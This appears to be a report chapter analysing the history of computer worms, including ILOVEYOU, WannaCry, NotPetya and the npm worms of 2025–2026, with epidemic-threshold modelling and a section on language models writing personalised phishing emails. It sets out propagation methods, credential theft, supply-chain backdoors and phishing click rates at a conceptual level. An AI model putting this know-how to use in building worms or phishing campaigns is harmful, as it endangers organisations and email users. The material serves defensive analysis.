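Slammer spread without human help, but it needed a flaw in Microsoft's database software. An email worm doesn't need a flaw if its recipients run it themselves. Most of the major worms between 1999 and 2004 spread by email. The best known, ILOVEYOU, took about two weeks of one person's work to write, according to an estimate that Halstead and Righetti cite.

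### ILOVEYOU

The first reports of the ILOVEYOU worm came from Asia on 4 May 2000. It arrived in an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and the text "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me" (Nextgov, *How the 'love' virus works*, 2000). The attachment was called LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs. The ending ".vbs" marked it as a program in Visual Basic Script, a simple language that Windows could run directly. But the University of Queensland (2000) warned that computers did not always display that ending. Anyone who saw only the rest of the name would have taken the file for harmless plain text.

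Opening the attachment ran the worm, which used Outlook, Microsoft's email software, to send the same message to every entry in every address book on the computer (CERT/CC, 2000). It also searched the computer's disks and any shared network drives for certain types of file, such as pictures, and overwrote them with copies of itself. Owners could rarely recover these files without a backup, and opening one ran the worm again.

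Elias Levy, who ran the security mailing list Bugtraq, almost didn't post about the worm there because it "exploits no new flaws" (Levy, 2000). Outlook let any program the user ran read the address book and send mail, so once a user opened the worm, it could mail itself to that user's contacts. The difficult step was getting the worm to run on a new computer, and recipients did that themselves by opening it.

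The worm followed the working day from Asia to Europe and then to the United States. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), GAO's testimony to the Senate, describes how official warnings lagged behind it. The FBI's warning centre heard of the worm at 5:45am Eastern time and posted its first public notice at 11am. Twelve of the 20 federal agencies GAO asked had found out from their own users. Seven of the 20 escaped widespread infection, mostly because they did not rely on Outlook. At the Department of Justice and a few other places, many copies arrived but few people opened them, because staff had learned to distrust unexpected emails.

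### How many computers it infected

By the evening of 4 May, CERT had received reports covering more than 420,000 hosts, and by 8 May the total had passed 500,000. These figures include only organisations that chose to report, so the true number was probably higher. Halstead and Righetti list about 50 million, roughly a hundred times CERT's total.

The higher figure, 50 million infections, is doubtful. At the Department of Energy, between 10% and 20% of machines needed cleaning. At that rate, 50 million infections would require 250 to 500 million equally exposed computers, which seems too many for 2000. The same list gives about 500,000 infections for the 2004 worm MyDoom, but Zou, Towsley and Gong state in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense* that MyDoom infected more users than any earlier email worm. If that is true, the two figures cannot both be right.

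Messages are easier to count than infections, but they are a poor measure of how many computers were infected, because one infected computer could send thousands. The Veterans Health Administration alone received seven million messages. Cost estimates were no more reliable, ranging from $100 million to over $10 billion.

### Melissa and MyDoom

Melissa appeared on Friday 26 March 1999 as a macro, a small program inside a Microsoft Word document. Like ILOVEYOU, it needed someone to open the attachment, as CERT's *CA-99-04-Melissa-Macro-Virus* (1999) explains. But it mailed itself only to the first 50 addresses it found, and it arrived just before a weekend. Brock gives both as reasons why it spread more slowly than ILOVEYOU. The Veterans Health Administration received 750,000 copies of Melissa, about a tenth as many as it received of ILOVEYOU. Melissa disrupted thousands of companies but did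 no reported permanent damage to their systems, according to Rhodes (1999), in *Information Security*.

MyDoom was better disguised, since many of its messages looked like automatic notices that an email could not be delivered. Zou and colleagues attribute its success to this kind of trickery. It added infected computers to a botnet and left their files alone. It also took more work to create, an estimated eight months for one person.

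### Why address books make a different network

An email worm can reach only people whose email addresses are on the machines it infects, whereas a worm that picks network addresses at random can reach any computer as easily as any other. This limits the email worm less than one might expect, partly because recipients trust messages from people they know, and partly because a few people have very many contacts.

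Suppose 9,900 people have 10 contacts each, another 100 people have 1,000 each, and every contact is mutual. The average person has about 20 contacts. But the 100 well-connected people make up about half of all address book entries, so they receive about half of the worm's messages. The average message therefore reaches someone with about 500 contacts, and the outbreak grows if people open more than about one message in 500. If everyone had 20 contacts, it would grow only if they opened more than about one in 20.

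This minimum is the epidemic threshold. If k is the number of contacts a person has, a standard approximation is

threshold = (average of k) / (average of k²)

Squaring gives the well-connected people much more weight, which is why they lower the threshold so far.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, argued that some networks have no epidemic threshold, meaning no infection rate below which a virus must die out. They wanted to explain a pattern in virus reports from 1996 to 2000. Typical strains infected only a tiny share of computers, yet survived for 6 to 14 months, even though antivirus updates usually came out within days or weeks. With an ordinary threshold, a virus should either spread widely or die out quickly. It would stay at a low level only if its infection rate happened to be just above the threshold, which is unlikely for hundreds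 of different viruses.

Their explanation was that email follows a scale-free network, in which the share of people with k contacts falls in proportion to k^(−γ), with γ between 2 and 3. As such a network grows, the average of k² grows without limit, so the threshold shrinks towards zero. They simulated networks of up to 8.5 million computers with six links each on average, and found that the infected share settled at roughly

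2e^(−1/(3λ))

where λ is the rate at which an infected computer infects each neighbour, divided by the rate at which owners clean infected computers. If λ is 0.1, about 7% of computers stay infected. If it is 0.05, only about 0.25% do, but the virus still survives. If every computer had exactly six links, the threshold would be about 0.17 and both viruses would die out.

In *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) mapped a real email network using address books from a large university. Only about a quarter of the 16,881 active users had an address book, and these listed an average of 12 other people in the network. Some people had far more contacts than others, but very high contact counts were rarer than in a scale-free network. If everyone opened every message, a worm could reach about 54% of users.

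Newman and colleagues also found that protecting computers at random, roughly what antivirus software did, barely reduced the largest possible outbreak, but protecting the 10% of users with the largest address books almost eliminated it. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, thought 10% was probably too many to be practical. Some worms, such as Klez, took addresses from recent messages instead, and defenders would have to protect about 87% of users in that kind of network. Balthrop and colleagues therefore preferred to limit how many new contacts a computer could make in a given time, which would slow a worm whatever network it used.

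The university data probably understate how uneven the network was, because they leave out mailing lists and all contacts outside the university. Zou and colleagues looked at more than 800,000 Yahoo email groups and found that some had over 100,000 members. A worm that finds the address of one such group can reach everyone in it.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model, however, assumes that a computer can catch the same virus again as soon as it has been cleaned, whereas someone who has lost their photos to ILOVEYOU is unlikely to open it again. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) finds that when infection leaves lasting immunity, the threshold vanishes only if the network really is scale-free. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that even then, a real network's threshold is small but not zero, because the network has a limited number of people.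 So email worms probably faced a low threshold, which people's willingness to open attachments easily exceeded.

### Why email worms declined

A low threshold makes filtering difficult. In the invented network above, if people open 10% of the messages, each infection causes about 50 more. With a filter that stops 90% of the messages, each infection still causes about five. The filter has to stop more than 98% before the outbreak shrinks.

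The first filters against ILOVEYOU looked for its subject line. At least 14 versions with other subjects, such as "Joke" and "Mother's Day", soon appeared and got past them. Some agencies' filters also blocked warnings about the worm because they mentioned it by name. A better method was to block every attachment of a type that Windows could run, whatever the message said. In June 2000 Microsoft issued an Outlook update that did this and also asked users before letting another program read the address book. ILOVEYOU had relied on both the attachment and the address book to spread. Outlook later included both protections by default.

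Spam filters also improved. Halstead and Righetti report that Microsoft's filters caught more than 90% of spam in 2004, and that Google says its filters now catch more than 99.9%. These are the companies' own figures for spam in general, so they don't show how many copies of a new worm would get through. But in the invented network, raising the share of worm emails caught from 90% to 99.9% would turn a growing outbreak into one that dies almost at once. Automatic Windows updates also became common, although they would not have stopped a worm that didn't rely on a software flaw.

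Halstead and Righetti list 13 major worms from 1999 to 2004, ten of which spread at least partly by email. Of the four later worms they list, only the Storm Worm of 2007 did. Malicious email also became rarer. The security firm MessageLabs found it in 1 in 118 emails in 2007, according to Help Net Security's *Advanced malware techniques boost the underground economy*, and in 1 in 286 in 2009, according to Dark Reading's *MessageLabs '09 Report*.

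Attackers' aims had also changed. MIT IS&T's *Security-FYI Newsletter* (2008) noted that virus writers had moved from mass distribution to sophisticated botnets, which are worth more if nobody notices them. Sophos' *Security threat report* (2008) found that criminals were planting malicious code on innocent websites instead of emailing it, as more organisations defended their email. This suggests email filtering caused part of the shift, but nobody has separated the effect of filtering from the effect of the new aims.

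### What AI-written messages could bring back

Language models can write a different, plausible message for each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,741 employees of a German university. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. The researchers' software searched the web for each email address, and models running on the researchers' own hardware wrote a profile of the person and then an email, for about $0.03 per email. People clicked the link in 10% of these emails and about 4% of generic ones. When a researcher spent seven minutes on each email, the click rate was 24%, though only 100 people were in that group.

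The gap between 10% and 4% probably exaggerates the benefit of personalisation. The personalised emails went only to employees who had information about themselves online, while most of the generic ones went to employees who had none. When employees with information online received generic emails, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. But the university had warned everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were small, so a real attacker might do better.

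*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates among 101 volunteers. Emails written entirely by AI drew clicks from 54% of recipients, the same as emails written by human experts, while ordinary scam emails drew clicks from 12%. The volunteers had told the researchers their field of work and had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, so the 54% is a poor guide to how the general public would respond. The comparison between AI and human experts is more useful, but each group had only about 25 people.

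The experiment closest to an email worm is *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), in which about 9,000 employees of one organisation received phishing emails that seemed to come from inside it. When the sender appeared to be a supervisor, AI-written emails worked about as well as human-written ones. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated 35 AI-written emails and were less suspicious of those with a more credible sender.

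However, email worms never needed persuasive writing to spread. One clumsy sentence from a familiar sender was enough in 2000, and later defences worked mainly by stopping the attachment from arriving or running. AI could help a worm more by making every copy different, so that filters have no common text to look for. When Czybik and colleagues tested their emails on the university's commercial filter, it flagged 1 of 3,949. Defenders can use language models too. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, identified phishing with about 97% accuracy in a set of 381 emails, with no false alarms.

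These experiments also counted clicks, and clicking a link does much less than opening ILOVEYOU did. It opens a web page, but taking over the computer still requires an exploit or a person willing to download and run a program. The page could instead ask for the person's email password. An attacker could then email everyone in that account's address book and spread from account to account, unless a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, stopped them. At the speed and cost Czybik and colleagues report, one graphics processor would take about 75 minutes to produce personalised emails to 100 contacts, at a cost of $3. ILOVEYOU sent its copies from the victim's own computer, at no cost to its author.

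## WannaCry and the danger of many machines sharing one flaw

A worm with a good exploit can spread without anyone opening it, but only to machines that have the flaw. The more of these machines there are, the faster it spreads. Their number is largest when nearly everyone runs the same software. Security researchers call this a software monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy.

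### The argument against monoculture

In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance endangered society, and that only breaking up the monoculture could remove the danger (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). Windows then had 94% of its consumer market in the United States.

A country can protect a few irreplaceable computers, such as those that run air traffic control, by putting skilled people in charge of them, but it can't do this for millions of ordinary PCs. An attack on those PCs becomes a danger to society if it spreads from one to the next, which is easy for a worm when they run the same software. A spare computer protects a hospital against a chance breakdown, but it gives little protection against a worm that can infect both machines through the same flaw.

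Geer and colleagues therefore proposed a mix of operating systems, with none running on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. They also wanted governments to make Microsoft offer its Office programs on rival systems, so that customers could switch without losing them.

Their publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, though it said they had reached their conclusions independently. Some of their claims look stretched. They assumed that flaws increase with the square of the amount of code, which implied that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors. But the argument about monoculture does not depend on that estimate, since even one flaw is dangerous if every machine has it.

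Their claim that the 50% rule would remove the risk seems too optimistic. By the growth equation, halving the number of vulnerable hosts would have lengthened Slammer's doubling time from about 8.5 seconds to 17, still far too fast for anyone to react. A hospital that loses half its computers is also in serious trouble. And a worm can carry several exploits. Nimda, in 2001, could spread through any of five vulnerabilities. But somebody has to find or make each extra exploit, so diversity gives more protection when good exploits are scarce.

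### How uniformity helps defenders

The main counterargument is that uniformity also makes patching quick and cheap. When everyone runs the same software, one company can write one patch and send it to everybody. When people run different software, several companies have to fix their own flaws, and each organisation needs staff who can look after every system it runs. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that many customers found updates difficult partly because their systems were complex and diverse. Microsoft had an obvious interest in this view, but some English hospitals reported the same problem.

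Geer and colleagues had already explained why a patch might not be enough. Many ordinary users don't understand patches or want to think about them. People who run critical systems are often afraid to install one before testing it, in case it breaks something. Microsoft was then issuing a patch about every six days, and few users could keep up. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) made the related point that a monoculture in farming needs ever more energy and fertiliser to keep it going.

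The reply also doesn't hold for zero-days. The flaw WannaCry used had been a zero-day for years, but the patch was 59 days old by the time of the outbreak.

### From the NSA's exploit to the outbreak

The NSA's exploit for the Windows file-sharing flaw was called EternalBlue. The agency used it for more than five years, according to Arkansas Online, and one of its former hackers compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". If someone else had built a worm that used EternalBlue in those years, even well-maintained Windows machines would have been vulnerable.

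The NSA then lost control of its tools. Fifteen months into the investigation, officials still did not know whether an outsider had hacked the agency, an insider had leaked the files, or both, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers offered to auction a set of files. The NSA knew the files included EternalBlue, according to emptywheel's *In Media Res* (2018), a post on a national security blog. Once the agency learned that others had the exploit, it told Microsoft about the flaw.

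According to a criminal complaint from the U.S. Department of Justice, Microsoft released a patch on 14 March for the versions of Windows it still supported, which did not include Windows XP, and a month later the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for anyone to download. Security specialists were alarmed at first because they thought the leaked tools used zero-days, flaws with no patch available. After they found that Microsoft had already patched most of the flaws, Fortune (2017) called the release a dud.

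Within days, a researcher at the security company RiskSense began posting his analysis of the exploit. On 9 May the company published its own version of the code so that security testers could check their clients' computers. WannaCry appeared three days later. According to the FBI, its makers had included RiskSense's code in the worm. If so, they did not have to work out how to adapt the NSA's exploit, because RiskSense had already done it.

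Smith blamed governments for stockpiling vulnerabilities and compared the leak to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. In January 2020 the NSA reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, which suggests it had become more willing to disclose such flaws.

### A strong exploit in a weak program

Microsoft noted in an early analysis of WannaCry that ransomware, which encrypts files and demands payment, usually arrives by email and does not spread quickly. WannaCry's makers combined ransomware with a worm. On each new host, the program first tried to contact a particular web address. If it got no answer, it encrypted the files, displayed its ransom demand and looked for more machines to infect.

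WannaCry searched both the local network and random internet addresses, according to Sophos. When it found a machine with the flaw, it used EternalBlue to copy itself there and run the copy without any action by the user. The random search had to find only one exposed machine in an organisation, because the local search could then find the others. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official inquiry into the attack on England's National Health Service (NHS).

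The ransom scheme was crude. Criminals normally give each victim a separate Bitcoin address so they can tell who has paid, but WannaCry used three addresses for everyone. The money was also easy to trace. WannaCry collected about $140,000, according to Threatpost's *Someone Failed to Contain WannaCry*, or less than a dollar per infected computer.

ICO's *NHS cyber attack* quotes Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, calling WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack", which is a fair description of everything except the exploit. Most of the experts Halstead and Righetti surveyed thought that making an exploit of this quality was much harder than any other part of building such a worm, often by a factor of ten or more. WannaCry's exploit came from a state agency. The makers' lack of skill cost them most of the ransom money, but the worm still encrypted victims' files, whether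 or not anyone could pay properly. Halstead and Righetti put the worldwide cost at about $1 billion.

### The web address that stopped it

One of the makers' mistakes limited the harm. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, describes what happened in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The outbreak began at about 8am UTC on Friday 12 May. After lunch that day, he saw reports of infections in hospitals across the country and got a copy of the worm. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody owned. He registered the address, which cost $10.69 according to a Guardian report that BGR quotes.

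Hutchins did not know that registering the address would stop the worm. Malware often receives commands from a web address, and he had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year to count infected machines and look for ways to stop the malware. That evening a colleague told him that registering this one had set off the encryption, while another researcher reported the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. He then blocked his test machine from reaching the address, and the worm encrypted its files. This meant that every new copy able to reach the address would now shut itself down. Machines that could not reach it were still at risk, and files that the worm had already encrypted stayed encrypted.

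Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it checked the address. One theory is that its makers wanted a way to turn it off. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run malware in a sandbox, a sealed test system, and some sandboxes answer requests for any web address, even an unregistered one. An answer from an unregistered address would therefore be a sign that the worm was being studied. Other malware had checked for this more carefully, by trying five random addresses each time. WannaCry always tried the same one, so when Hutchins registered it, every copy behaved as if it were in a sandbox.

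Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, finds neither theory convincing, because malware authors know that researchers quickly register such addresses. He argues that someone was bound to register this one, and Hutchins was the first. So the greater luck was that the worm's makers had included the check at all, and after its release luck affected mainly how many hours it ran.

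The kill switch would have been easy to remove. Hutchins warned of this the next day, and by 15 May a version with a different address was circulating. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered that address too and received about one connection per second. By then Microsoft had released a patch for Windows XP, and organisations had spent the weekend installing patches.

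### The effect on English hospitals

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and mental health services in England, although it did not target the NHS specifically. The National Audit Office found that the worm had locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. Of the other 46, some were disrupted because they shared records with an infected trust, and others because they shut down their own email and computers as a precaution when no central advice had reached them. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

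Staff went back to pen and paper, and at some hospitals they could not send scans or test results to doctors. Five trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494, including operations. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. No NHS organisation paid the ransom.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used national hospital records to compare infected trusts with the rest. During the week of the attack, infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients per day, including 4% fewer emergency cases and 9% fewer planned ones, and visits to their accident and emergency (A&E) departments also fell by 6%. They cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. English hospitals cancel about 160,000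 in an ordinary week, so the attack raised the national total by less than a tenth. Activity across all trusts was close to normal.

Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million, or £35 million if the worm had hit every trust equally hard. Neither figure included family doctors or repairs. The health department put the total at about £92 million, of which £73 million was for IT work to recover data and systems. Most of the rest was an estimate that assumed the worm had disrupted 1% of services. Even so, the repairs probably cost far more than the missed treatment.

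NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients, and Ghafur and colleagues found no significant change in deaths in A&E. Across England, 310 people died in A&E during the week of the attack, compared with 360 the week before. But this is weak evidence that nobody died because of WannaCry. The average trust had about 0.3 A&E deaths a day, and the margin of error in the comparison was about 0.1 either way, so the study could have missed a rise of up to a third at the infected trusts. It also did not count people who died on the wards or at home, or anyone who died months later because of a delayed cancer diagnosis. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

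### Why hospitals had not installed the patch

More than 90% of NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a free patch existed. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7 without the patch. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had told trusts to install it. But NHS Digital could not order them to, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed.

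This supports Geer and colleagues' warning that many users would not patch, but the reply to them also holds up fairly well. According to Microsoft, computers with automatic updates on already had the patch. By the evening of 14 May, 44% of family doctors' practices had it too, though some may have installed it before the attack. Uniformity made protection easier, but this was of little use to organisations where nobody made sure the patch was installed. Trusts could also have kept the worm out by setting up their firewalls properly, whether or not they had patched.

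Some trusts told the National Audit Office that they struggled to manage many different versions of Windows. About 5% of NHS equipment still ran Windows XP, including some scanners that only the manufacturer could update. Running many versions made these trusts' systems harder to manage but didn't protect them, because the old and new versions shared the same flaw.

People were slow to stop using old software after WannaCry. *Ransomware*, a review of attacks on Windows networks, reports that two years later more than a million computers on the public internet still had the old version of the file-sharing system switched on. About 2,300 NHS computers were still running Windows XP.

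### Who made it, and whether it escaped

Ten days after the outbreak, the security firm Symantec said that a hacking group linked to North Korea was "highly likely" to be responsible (Fortune, *Experts Say It’s ‘Highly Likely’ North Korea Was Behind the WannaCry Ransomware*, 2017). Symantec had found code from the group's earlier attacks in early versions of WannaCry. The US and British governments blamed North Korea that December. In 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok (press release, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*).

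The FBI linked the first version of WannaCry to the group through shared code. It then argued that the same people had made the version that spread in May, partly because nobody was known to have published the earlier versions. It also found that someone using a North Korean internet address had read the RiskSense researcher's blog several times in the weeks before the outbreak. The blog visits are weak evidence compared with the unpublished code, since many security professionals must have read the same blog.

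The blog emptywheel doubts the attribution. It notes that someone at the same North Korean address had been visiting Microsoft's technical website since 23 March, before the exploit leaked, and argues that this and the January auction make other culprits more likely. But the patch had been public since 14 March, so the visitor could have taken an interest in it without inside knowledge, and the FBI did not know which pages the visitor had read.

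Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, believes that WannaCry escaped before its makers had finished it. He told Threatpost that the code contained "mind-blowing mistakes" and that he was 100% sure nobody had meant to release this version. He suggested that it had spread to the internet from an unpatched test machine. His best argument is that WannaCry's kill switch accepted any answer, whereas earlier malware from North Korean hackers checked cryptographically that it was talking to its real controllers. Such a check would have stopped Hutchins from taking over the address.

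Williams is too certain, because people who released the worm deliberately but in a hurry could have made the same mistakes. They had only three days after RiskSense published its code. The security company Recorded Future proposed a different accident, a "targeted attack gone horribly wrong", according to IBTimes UK's *'Targeted attack gone wrong'*. The company also relied on the shared Bitcoin addresses, which suggest that the makers expected few victims. But a worm meant for chosen targets would have had no reason to search random IP addresses across the internet.

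## NotPetya and spread through trusted updates and stolen passwords

The March 2017 Windows patch protected machines from WannaCry but not from NotPetya, which struck about six weeks after WannaCry, on 27 June. NotPetya carried the same NSA exploit, but it also arrived inside a software update and logged in to other machines with stolen passwords, neither of which required a flaw in Windows.

### The altered update

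M.E.Doc is a tax accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used. Like most software, it regularly checked its maker's server for updates. In 2017 attackers got into the maker's systems and hid a backdoor in one of the program's files. This code gave them remote control of a customer's computer. The security company ESET (2017) found the backdoor in three updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June. ESET thought the attackers must have had M.E.Doc's source code to add it.

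The backdoor was hard to notice because it never contacted an unfamiliar server. It added the information it collected to M.E.Doc's normal update requests and carried out any commands that came back. According to Cisco Talos, a security research group, the attackers had used a stolen login to make the update server forward connections to a machine they controlled. They sent out the worm on 27 June, and Microsoft (2017) recorded M.E.Doc's updater starting it at about 10:30 GMT.

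The attackers had apparently tried this once before. On 18 May, three days after the second altered update, different ransomware went out to M.E.Doc users but infected few machines. ESET suggests this was because a clean update on 17 May, which the attackers had not expected, had replaced the backdoor on most customers' machines. Prompt updating therefore probably protected customers in May, although it put them at risk in June.

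### Logging in to the next machine

Windows keeps the login details of current users in memory so that they don't have to retype a password every time they open a shared folder. A program with administrator rights can read those details. NotPetya read them using a modified version of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool. It then used the stolen details to copy itself to another machine by ordinary file transfer, and started the copy with PsExec or WMIC, tools that administrators use to run programs remotely.

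Suppose a company has patched 999 of its 1,000 PCs. WannaCry could infect only the unpatched one. But if a technician whose account works on every PC were still logged in to that machine, NotPetya could steal the technician's login details and use them to log in to the other 999. Microsoft warned that such access was common, so a single infected machine could be enough to affect a whole network.

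The worm also had better ways to find targets than guessing. If it reached one of the servers that manage a network, it requested a list of the machines on that network.

NotPetya used EternalBlue and EternalRomance, another leaked exploit, against machines without the March patch. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-014* (2017) reports that the worm tried the exploits first and used stolen passwords if they failed. But *Petya Ransomware*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes password theft as the first method and usually the most effective. The order matters little, because the worm needed only one method to work on each machine. An exploit could also give it access to an unpatched machine that held the password to many patched ones.

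A patch would not have stopped NotPetya from spreading through stolen passwords, because companies need their administrators to be able to log in remotely. Companies could only have limited what one stolen password gave access to, for example by giving fewer people administrator accounts or by dividing up the network.

Gofman (2017), a researcher at Microsoft, called NotPetya's methods of spreading "sophisticated and well tested", a description that doesn't fit WannaCry. But NotPetya still followed a fixed list of steps.

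### Ransomware that nobody could pay off

After infecting a machine, NotPetya scheduled a restart for at least ten minutes later, which gave it time to spread. It encrypted the owner's documents and, if it had administrator rights, overwrote the code that starts the computer. When the machine restarted, it showed a fake disk-check message. The worm demanded $300 in Bitcoin.

Paying the ransom almost certainly did not help victims recover their files. Ransomware normally gives each victim an identifying number so that the criminals can find the right key, but CISA found no link between NotPetya's numbers and its encryption keys. The email provider had also shut down the address that the attackers used to confirm payments.

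Microsoft found that the ransom note contained an encrypted copy of the key to the machine's files. Only the attackers could decrypt it, so they might have been able to recover some files. However, the worm had damaged the part of the disk needed to start the computer, and CISA thought recovery unlikely. ESET concluded that the makers wanted to cause damage and used the ransom demand as a disguise.

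### Maersk

Maersk, a Danish company, handled about one in seven of the world's shipping containers at the time. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Petya Ransomware Cyber-Attack on Maersk*, the worm came in through accounting software on a computer in the company's Odessa office and spread across the whole network. Maersk's shipping line was briefly unable to accept new electronic bookings on its own systems.

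On the day of the attack, Fortune (2017) relayed a Dutch broadcaster's report that the worm had hit 17 container terminals run by Maersk's ports business. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* gives the number as 76 ports. But Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* lists 74 terminals in total, so the higher figure probably reflects the size of the business rather than the number of terminals where work stopped.

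Maersk's most serious loss was its domain controllers, the servers that hold a map of the company's network and control who can log in to what. Its roughly 150 domain controllers constantly copied their data to one another so any one could replace any other, but NotPetya wiped them at the same time. Staff found recent backups of almost every other server but none of the domain controllers.

The one surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the worm could reach it, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). The office's internet connection was so slow that sending the data to the recovery team in England would have taken days, and nobody in the office had a British visa. An employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London, according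 to WIRED's account as quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018).

Maersk announced on 3 July that it could reopen its key applications (Smith, 2017, *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*), but rebuilding everything took longer. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take at least six months. Supply Chain Dive also quotes him as saying that Maersk lost only 20% of its volume while it worked essentially without computers.

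Maersk estimated that NotPetya reduced its profits by $250 million to $300 million. That was about 1% of its revenue for the year, but equal to at least 70% of the underlying profit that remained. The disruption was brief, and Maersk's shipping line still carried 3% more cargo in 2017 than in 2016. Maersk's loss was only about 3% of the roughly $10 billion that Halstead and Righetti estimate NotPetya cost worldwide.

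### Why it hit companies outside Ukraine

NotPetya's makers knew more about their victims than most attackers do. Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an official identification number, and the backdoor in M.E.Doc collected these numbers, so the attackers could tell exactly which organisations they had reached. They also seem to have left out the random search of the internet that spread WannaCry around the world. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* describes NotPetya as limited to internal networks.

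But a company's internal network can span many countries. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices used M.E.Doc too, and those offices shared a network with the rest of the company, and sometimes with its business partners. CIS attributes the wide outbreak to these connections. Microsoft saw more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and infections in 64 other countries, including Russia. Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer, reported an attack on its servers the same day, though its production continued.

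Once released, the worm did not check which country a machine was in. Microsoft found exceptions in the worm's code, but they depended on which programs the machine was running.

The damage in Russia is therefore only weak evidence against Russian responsibility. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, the CIA attributed the attack in January 2018 to hackers connected to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The following month the White House publicly blamed the Russian military. ESET had already linked NotPetya to TeleBots, a group it connected with similar attacks on Ukraine through other companies' software.

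### Shai-Hulud and the npm registry

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. npm is the largest registry of JavaScript packages. One package often depends on many others, and installing it installs them all. A package can also contain a script that runs automatically during installation. Anyone who can publish a new version of a popular package can therefore run code on many programmers' computers.

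In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began to spread this way. When someone installed an infected package, the worm searched their computer for credentials such as passwords and access tokens (codes that let a program log in on its owner's behalf). If it found a programmer's npm login, it signed in as them, added itself to their other packages and published the new versions. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500 infected packages. Some came from the security company CrowdStrike, according to *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) by the CERT Coordination Center, which was set up after the Morris worm.

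Shai-Hulud carried out the four tasks of a worm using features that npm provided for legitimate users. A stolen account gave it access and determined which packages it could change. Publishing a package copied the worm, and the installation script started it.

Shai-Hulud didn't need a good exploit to spread, which counts against the view that worms are limited mainly by the supply of good exploits. However, it could spread only through people who publish packages, a much smaller group than the owners of Windows PCs. It also stole credentials and left most victims' files alone, so it is not yet an example of a data-damaging worm on the scale of NotPetya.

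A second version, in November 2025, came closer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites the security company Datadog's count of 796 affected packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. If this version could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it destroyed the files in the user's home folder. Nobody has shown how often this happened.

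Some companies also risked reinfecting themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) describes companies that had published infected packages to their customers and also used them internally. When staff rebuilt a clean machine from the company's own software, the worm could return.

### The worms of 2026

On 11 May 2026, attackers behind a successor called Mini Shai-Hulud published 84 infected versions of 42 packages from one project, TanStack, in six minutes, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*.

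A larger outbreak followed on 4 August. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 packages infected in under four hours. The attackers had taken over one programmer's account on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing source code, and used it to infect 11 packages. The worm then stole credentials and used them to infect the other 433.

The first 11 packages passed a check designed to catch tampering. npm packages can carry a signed record, known as provenance, of the source code and build process that produced them. The attackers changed the source code and let the project's own release system publish the result, so the record was genuine. M.E.Doc's altered updates also came from the proper server, so its customers had the same problem.

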